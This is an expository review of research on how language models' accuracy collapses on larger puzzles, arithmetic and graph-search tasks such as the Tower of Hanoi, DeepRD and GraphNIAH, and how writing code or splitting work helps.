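In 2025, a similar argument arose over reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested such models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, on four puzzles of increasing size. On each puzzle, accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. Near that size, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they were far below their output limit.

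Giving the models an algorithm didn't help them solve the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping, in which red and blue checkers have to swap sides. The models evidently had trouble carrying out the steps, not just finding them.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the models failed in the experiment because of practical limits rather than poor reasoning. (Lawsen credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing.) A solution for $N$ disks takes $2^N - 1$ moves, at about 10 tokens per move, so a model limited to 64,000 tokens can't list the moves for 13 or more disks. Some models also stopped early and wrote that they were keeping the answer short. When Lawsen instead asked for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, several models usually wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though the number of trials was small.

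Lawsen also found that some of the puzzles were impossible. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is present. With a boat that holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs.

Shojaee and colleagues removed these cases and the largest Hanoi puzzles from a revised version of their paper, but kept their conclusion. Output limits can't explain most of the Hanoi failures, because the models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and listing the moves for eight disks takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen accepts that accuracy collapsed well before the limit, and suggests that models misjudge how much they can write. That could explain solutions that stop early, but not the illegal moves, which typically came around move 40 in the eight-disk puzzle.

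Accumulating errors explain the Hanoi results better. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so even with a constant error rate per move, accuracy appears to collapse suddenly when plotted against the number of disks. If 0.5% of moves go wrong, the model solves 86% of puzzles with five disks, 28% with eight and under 1% with ten. Raju and Netrapalli found a similar decline when they gave models a simple rule for every move. A constant rate doesn't fully explain the results, however, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet made over 100 correct moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve.

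River Crossing is the strongest evidence for Shojaee and colleagues' argument. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed with only three pairs, a puzzle that takes 11 moves, and typically made its first mistake after about four moves. The solution is too short for output limits or a low error rate per move to explain the failure. Unlike the Tower of Hanoi, the puzzle has no familiar rule that gives the next move, so the model has to search. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the model had also seen few examples of the puzzle in training.

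The programs that models wrote for Lawsen don't settle the question either. They show that a model can state the algorithm, but the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, so the model may have remembered the code.

### The same tasks in 2026

Newer models multiply much more accurately than those tested in 2023, but accuracy still falls as the graph grows. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that most models solve over 90% of three-digit problems without writing any steps, but that five-digit problems are still too hard for frontier models to solve this way. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), frontier models stayed above 50% accuracy up to eight digits, smaller models' accuracy collapsed at four, and every model failed at 15.

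The same is true of addition. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) found that accuracy fell as the number of digits grew for every model tested except Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution, which usually wrote a short Python script. Most mistakes came from carrying wrongly or lining up the wrong digits, which together made up 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors and 62.9% of GPT-5's. These mistakes look more like occasional local errors than ignorance of how to add.

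Code helps because the same short program can multiply numbers or move disks for problems of any size, and the computer carries out the steps. This agrees with Dziri and colleagues' advice to use transformers for tasks that need only a few steps.

A simpler tool, which searches the prompt for every occurrence of a variable, can also help. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) trained Mamba and other recurrent models with this tool on computation graphs written as Python code. The models then solved graphs of 1,000 nodes, far larger than those in training. Contrary to the 2023 conclusion, training on written steps can therefore carry over to larger graphs, at least when the model has help finding the inputs to each step.

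Large puzzles remain difficult without code. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested models including Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5 Pro on nine puzzles, among them the Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing. Accuracy often fell by more than 50% beyond a certain size, and longer reasoning didn't reliably help. They take sudden drops as a sign that models rely on heuristics instead of algorithms. But their own formula for the Tower of Hanoi, which multiplies the success rates of the individual moves, also predicts a sudden drop for a model that follows the right algorithm with occasional slips. (Their paper contains such a slip. Its example solution to a water-jug puzzle stops one step before the goal.)

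Solution length and the number of choices at each step are both poor predictors of which puzzles a model can learn. Lawsen argues that Blocks World, which involves rearranging stacks of blocks, is much harder than the Tower of Hanoi because it offers more choices. But when *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) trained small models on the same four puzzles, Blocks World was the only one they learned to any useful degree. One model solved 75% of ten-block puzzles, which were larger than any it had trained on.

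The idea that models match parts of graphs they have seen is harder to test on current models. Dziri and colleagues could count the matches because they created the fine-tuning data themselves, but the developers of frontier models don't publish their training data.

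## Frontier models on large graphs in the prompt

In the puzzles of the last section, a model has to work out which states exist and which moves connect them. A prompt can instead list every edge, as it did for the small transformers that failed to learn search on larger graphs. Frontier models are far larger and can write out their reasoning, so they can search much bigger graphs. Their accuracy still falls as the path gets longer, and many stop searching and answer that no path exists.

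### Lookaheads up to 800

In NLGraph, a test from 2023, a model is given the edges of a random graph and has to determine whether a path joins two of its nodes. On the hard questions, text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of the time, scored between 63% and 83%, depending on the prompt. In 2025, Rameshkumar and colleagues gave newer models the same graphs and asked for the full path. GPT-4o scored 75% and DeepSeek V3 79%. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, scored 96% and 99%.

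These scores are weak evidence that the models can search, because NLGraph's hard graphs are so dense that most nodes are only one or two steps apart. In a random graph with $N$ nodes, where each possible edge exists with probability $p$, the average distance between two nodes is about

$$\frac{\ln N - \gamma}{\ln(pN)} + \frac{1}{2}$$

where $\gamma$ is a constant, about 0.577. With 26 nodes and an edge probability of 0.3, the lowest values among the hard graphs, the average is 1.8. The lookahead can't exceed the distance to the goal, so on average it is below 2 as well.

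Rameshkumar and colleagues therefore built the Deep Reasoning Dataset, or DeepRD, by adapting the graph generator of Saparov and colleagues. Lookaheads range from 2 to 800, and the start node has 2, 4, 8 or 16 branches, with ten graphs for each combination. The dataset also includes unbranched chains of up to 1,536 steps. Paths never become exponentially long, as Tower of Hanoi solutions do, so the test avoids one objection raised in the dispute over puzzle collapse.

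Every model's accuracy fell abruptly as the lookahead grew, and it fell sooner on graphs with more branches. The reasoning models worked at longer lookaheads than the others, but they too failed at about 100 to 200. The researchers could afford to test the full o3 only at lookaheads of 300 and 512, where it found 10% of the paths on graphs with two branches and none on graphs with more.

They also rewrote each graph as a list of rules, such as "If someone is cetgu, they are imuack", and asked only for the next step of a proof. In this form, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at lookaheads between 10 and 64. It then levelled off near 50% with two branches and 25% with four, as it would if the models were guessing.

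### Overlooked edges

Output limits don't explain these failures. R1 and o3-mini rarely reached theirs, and they tended to write less as the lookahead grew.

The models also failed on long chains, which require no search. A model only has to find the edge that starts at the current node, follow it and repeat. When the researchers listed the edges in path order, all the models were nearly perfect. Rameshkumar and colleagues take this as evidence that reasoning ability is the limit. More specifically, the result suggests that the models have trouble finding one edge in a long, shuffled list, which Frydenlund identified as the main obstacle for small networks on the path-star task.

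R1's written reasoning supports this explanation. The researchers read 40 of its failed attempts at lookaheads of 300 or more. In 20 of them, R1 concluded that there was no path. It had overlooked a listed edge partway along a route in 15 of these and missed one of the branches at the start in the other 5. In the remaining 20, R1 gave a wrong path, and 16 of those paths contained an invented edge, often after R1 had overlooked a real one.

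As with the Tower of Hanoi, rare slips could make accuracy collapse even if the model's method is correct. A model that overlooks one edge in 300 would follow an 800-step branch without error only 7% of the time.

### Lookahead in real graphs and proofs

These failures matter in practice only if real problems have large lookaheads. Rameshkumar and colleagues measured the lookahead between pairs of nodes in several large graphs. A lookahead of 100 was at the 99th percentile both in a graph drawn from Wikidata and in a combined sample of 24 other datasets. Branching may be a greater obstacle, because some nodes in real graphs have thousands of outgoing edges, while the test had at most 16 branches.

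The researchers conclude that most real-world problems are easy enough for reasoning models. But people don't ask about random pairs of nodes, and the conclusion fits published proofs less well. In NaturalProofs, a collection of mathematical proofs, the median proof has 16 lines and a quarter have at least 32. On the next-step task, accuracy collapsed at lookaheads of about 16 to 32. If a line of proof equaled a step of lookahead, models would struggle with a large share of published proofs.

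The equivalence is doubtful, however. A line in a published proof often combines several earlier results, and its content usually gives some idea of where the argument is going. The researchers also tested models directly on the proofs by changing one detail, such as the direction of an inequality, and asking for the faulty line. Accuracy dropped sharply as the proofs got longer. The models sometimes reported errors in unaltered proofs too, and some of those proofs may really have been faulty, so the result is hard to interpret.

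### Longer names for the same graph

A larger graph also makes the prompt longer. In *Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models Through Graph Algorithm Problems*, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of prompt length from that of graph size by lengthening the names of the nodes without changing the graph. Each graph had 80 nodes and 200 edges. One task was to find three mutually linked nodes with the greatest total weight. DeepSeek R1 got the right answer in at least one attempt for every graph when prompts were 4,000 tokens long, but for only 22% of the graphs when they were 64,000 tokens long.

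The full GrAlgoBench benchmark has nine tasks on graphs of 8 to 160 nodes, sampled from real networks of streets, flights, web links and other connections. Most models scored below 50% on graphs with more than 120 nodes. They usually chose a suitable algorithm but made mistakes carrying it out. On search tasks, for example, Qwen3-32B's error rate was 35.3% for execution and 5.5% for choosing the wrong algorithm.

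The models also spent much of their output checking earlier steps, but in most cases fewer than 30% of these checks found an error. Zhang and colleagues call the rest ineffective. That seems too harsh, because a check that confirms a correct step may still be useful.

### Citation paths in GraphNIAH

*GraphNIAH* (Tran and Saparov, 2026) tested more recent models on real citations between scientific papers. NIAH stands for "needle in a haystack", a type of test that hides facts in a long, mostly irrelevant text. Here the needles are entries for papers, each with a list of references. The haystack is computer code, essays, books, Wikipedia passages or unrelated citation graphs. All the papers date from April 2026 or later, after the models' training cutoffs, so the models are unlikely to have memorised the citations.

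The model may follow citations in either direction. It has to judge whether one paper is reachable from another, choose which of four candidates is reachable, or count the papers reachable from a given one.

For each question, a program builds at least two separate trees of 100 to 250 papers. At depth $k$, each tree grows from a chain of $3k-2$ papers. At depth 4, the chain has ten papers, with the start at 4 and the goal at 7:

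1 – 2 – 3 – **4** – 5 – 6 – **7** – 8 – 9 – 10

The path from 4 to 7 takes three hops. The stretches from 4 back to 1 and from 7 to 10 are dead ends of the same length, and the second can mislead a model that works backward from the goal. The program then adds side branches from the citation database, more often to papers that already have some.

Depth is measured in papers rather than hops, so a depth of 32 means a path of 31 hops and a lookahead of 31. That lookahead is well below where reasoning models failed on DeepRD's edge lists, but within the range where they failed on its written rules.

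The format makes citations harder to follow backward than forward. Each entry lists the papers it cites but not the papers that cite it, so to go backward, the model has to find the paper's title in the reference lists of other entries.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers across all three tasks, with prompts of up to 200,000 tokens. Random guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Depth 4 | Depth 8 | Depth 16 | Depth 32 |
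|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87 | 83 | 87 | 59 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not run | 75 | 56 | 54 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71 | 62 | 57 | 52 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 75 | 56 | 47 | 41 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 65 | 48 | 42 | 38 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66 | 39 | 37 | 34 |

Each figure comes from 100 questions, so the margin of error is about 10 points either way. The order of the top three models at depth 32 is uncertain, but every model's overall decline is too large to be due to chance. Two smaller Qwen models did about as well as the one in the table.

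### Answering "no"

Most of the models' mistakes on yes-or-no questions were answering "no" when a path existed. GPT-5.6 Sol recognised 13 of 14 existing paths at depth 8, but only 3 of 20 at depth 16 and 1 of 21 at depth 32. It never reported a path that didn't exist. Because the correct answer to about half the questions was "no", it still scored 53% at depth 32, no better than guessing. GPT-5.6 Luna and the Qwen models showed the same pattern.

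Gemini 3.8 Flash made the opposite mistake. At depth 32, it answered all 21 questions correctly when a path existed, but got 14 of 22 wrong when there was no path. Its perfect score when a path existed therefore doesn't show that it found the paths.

The models did better on multiple-choice questions. At depth 32, GPT-5.6 Sol chose the right paper in 18 of 26 cases. Tran and Saparov suspected this was because the questions always had a reachable option, so they added a fifth option, that none of the papers was reachable, which was never correct. GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy fell from 68% to 14% and the smallest Qwen model's from 72% to 15%, while Gemini 3.8 Flash's stayed at 97%. The two models whose accuracy fell chose the new option about 85% of the time and wrote roughly half as much as before.

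Tran and Saparov conclude that the weaker models stop searching sooner when a negative answer is available. These models may also have guessed some of their correct answers when it was not. Papers linked by citations often share a topic, so a model could choose the candidate whose title most resembles the starting paper's. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote only about 640 tokens per question even without the fifth option. At ten tokens per title, that is enough to list 64 papers, but the four trees contain at least 400.

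### Counting, filler and reasoning effort

Such guesses don't help with counting, and GPT-5.6 Luna and the three Qwen models got no counts right. Half of Luna's counts were below about 30% of the true number, which also suggests that it stopped early. Gemini 3.8 Flash counted correctly 79% of the time in trees of 100 papers and 25% in trees of 250.

Question depth had no consistent effect on counting, and tree size had no consistent effect on multiple-choice questions. The graph description predicts both results, because counting requires visiting every paper, but a search can find a path without visiting most of the tree. Ruling out a path should also get harder in larger trees, but the models that answer "no" by default obscured this effect because they were right about missing paths at every tree size.

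More filler had little effect. When Tran and Saparov raised the prompt limit from 200,000 to 922,000 tokens, Gemini 3.8 Flash's accuracy fell from 71% to 60%, but the longer length had only 50 questions, so the difference could be chance. GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy hardly changed. Irrelevant text seems easier to ignore than the text Zhang and colleagues added to node names, which the models had to read and copy at every step.

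All of these results come from models set to low reasoning effort. Higher effort raised GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy from 38% to 48% but used eight times as many output tokens. It didn't reliably improve accuracy for Gemini 3.8 Flash or the smallest Qwen model. Tran and Saparov didn't test higher effort on GPT-5.6 Sol, so its poor results at depths 16 and 32 may partly reflect the low setting.

### High scores on Graphwalks

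Models have done much better on Graphwalks, which OpenAI has used to test how well its models handle long prompts. LLM Stats' *Graphwalks BFS <128k* describes the task as running a breadth-first search on a graph in the prompt and returning the nodes at a specified depth. For prompts under 128,000 tokens, AI Stats lists scores of 77.3% for o3, 78.3% for GPT-5, 94% for GPT-5.2 and 93% for GPT-5.4.

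Scores are lower on longer prompts. For prompts above 128,000 tokens, LLM Stats' *Graphwalks BFS >128k* lists scores of 80.0% for Claude Mythos Preview, 61.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 45.4% for GPT-5.5. Anthropic also included the test in its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. According to a summary on jc-aiwiki, the model scored 79.4% on million-token prompts, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 68.1%.

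The companies' later documents include other long-context tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 lists ProgramBench, a programming test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports MRCR, which tests whether a model can retrieve particular items from a long text. With prompts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol can therefore retrieve items from longer prompts than those in which it missed 20 of 21 citation paths. Following a long series of links seems much harder than finding individual items, although OpenAI reports each model's best result at any effort setting.

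Graphwalks falls between these two tasks. The model has to follow links, but the prompt specifies how many steps to take. Every node at that distance belongs in the answer, so the model doesn't have to choose between branches. In GraphNIAH, the model doesn't know how far away the goal is or whether a path exists, and has to decide when to stop looking.

The conditions also differ. According to jc-aiwiki, Anthropic ran its tests at maximum effort, whereas Tran and Saparov used low effort, and none of the models with Graphwalks scores above were tested on GraphNIAH. Running the same models on both tests at the same effort would show how much of the gap comes from the tasks.

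### Handing the search to a program

Models can avoid most of these errors by writing a program to do the search. Zhang and colleagues had three models use code on some of their graph problems. The table shows the percentage of problems with at least one correct attempt, without and with code, on graphs of 121 to 160 nodes.

| Task | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heaviest triangle | 60 → 92 | 87 → 90 | 87 → 99 |
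| Number of nodes within *k* steps | 36 → 97 | 43 → 100 | 27 → 100 |
| Minimum spanning tree | 0 → 88 | 0 → 92 | 0 → 100 |

(A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of edges that connects all the nodes.)

The program finds the edges and keeps track of visited nodes, the steps where the models most often fail. The model only has to recognise the problem and write a suitable algorithm. Zhang and colleagues left code out of their main evaluation to measure the models' own reasoning. For someone who just needs the answer, the scores with code are more relevant.

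This approach works well when a program can read the edges directly. If the graph is implicit in prose, such as a novel in which characters influence one another, the model has to extract each edge first and can overlook some. Other tools, such as the one in Search-on-Graph-R1, only fetch edges, so the model can still follow the wrong one.

### Graph tests and mathematical research

Rameshkumar and colleagues also argued in October 2025 that reasoning models are unlikely to succeed at automated research if they can't generalise to more complex problems. They consider DeepRD a lower bound on the difficulty of realistic reasoning, so a system that can solve new real-world problems of similar complexity should do well on it.

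In 2026, AI systems helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. One advance concerns small gaps between prime numbers. For more than a decade, the best result was that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann recently lowered this bound to 240. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra then helped lower it to 186. The model also improved a bound on unusually large gaps between primes, changing a term that had stood for more than 80 years.

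These results count against the prediction, but they don't show that the same model can fail at graph search and succeed at research. Tran and Saparov didn't test GPT-6 Astra, which may be better at finding paths than the models they did test. GPT-5.6 Sol provides a closer comparison. At low effort it recognised only one of 21 citation paths at depth 32, yet its best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, was 83.0%. (GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%.)

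A model can be good at mathematics and poor at these tests because the tests lack most of the clues that guide a mathematical search. DeepRD's node labels are arbitrary, so a model can't tell from the labels 227 and 860 which node leads to the goal. In mathematics, a model can use the thousands of proofs it has seen to judge which step is promising. Lookahead measures how far a solver without such clues would have to search, so it can greatly overstate the difficulty for a solver that has them.

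Researchers can also run a model many times and keep only what works. Suppose a model finds a proof in 5% of its attempts. It would score 5% on a test that allows one attempt per problem, but 100 independent attempts would produce at least one proof 99.4% of the time. Someone must still be able to recognise the correct proof, which is usually easier than finding it.

Mathematicians also divide long arguments into lemmas, which they can check separately. A model that makes one mistake every 300 steps on average would complete a 300-step argument without error only 37% of the time. If it splits the argument into ten equal parts, checks each one and repeats any that fail, it needs about 11 attempts in total across the ten parts.

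The prediction is more plausible for tasks that require complete coverage of a long text and can't easily be handed to a program. Rameshkumar and colleagues give the example of explaining a character's motive in a role-playing game, where some chains of dialogue run to more than 2,000 turns. If a model misses the relevant scene and replies that there was no motive, the user would have to read the dialogue to check the answer.
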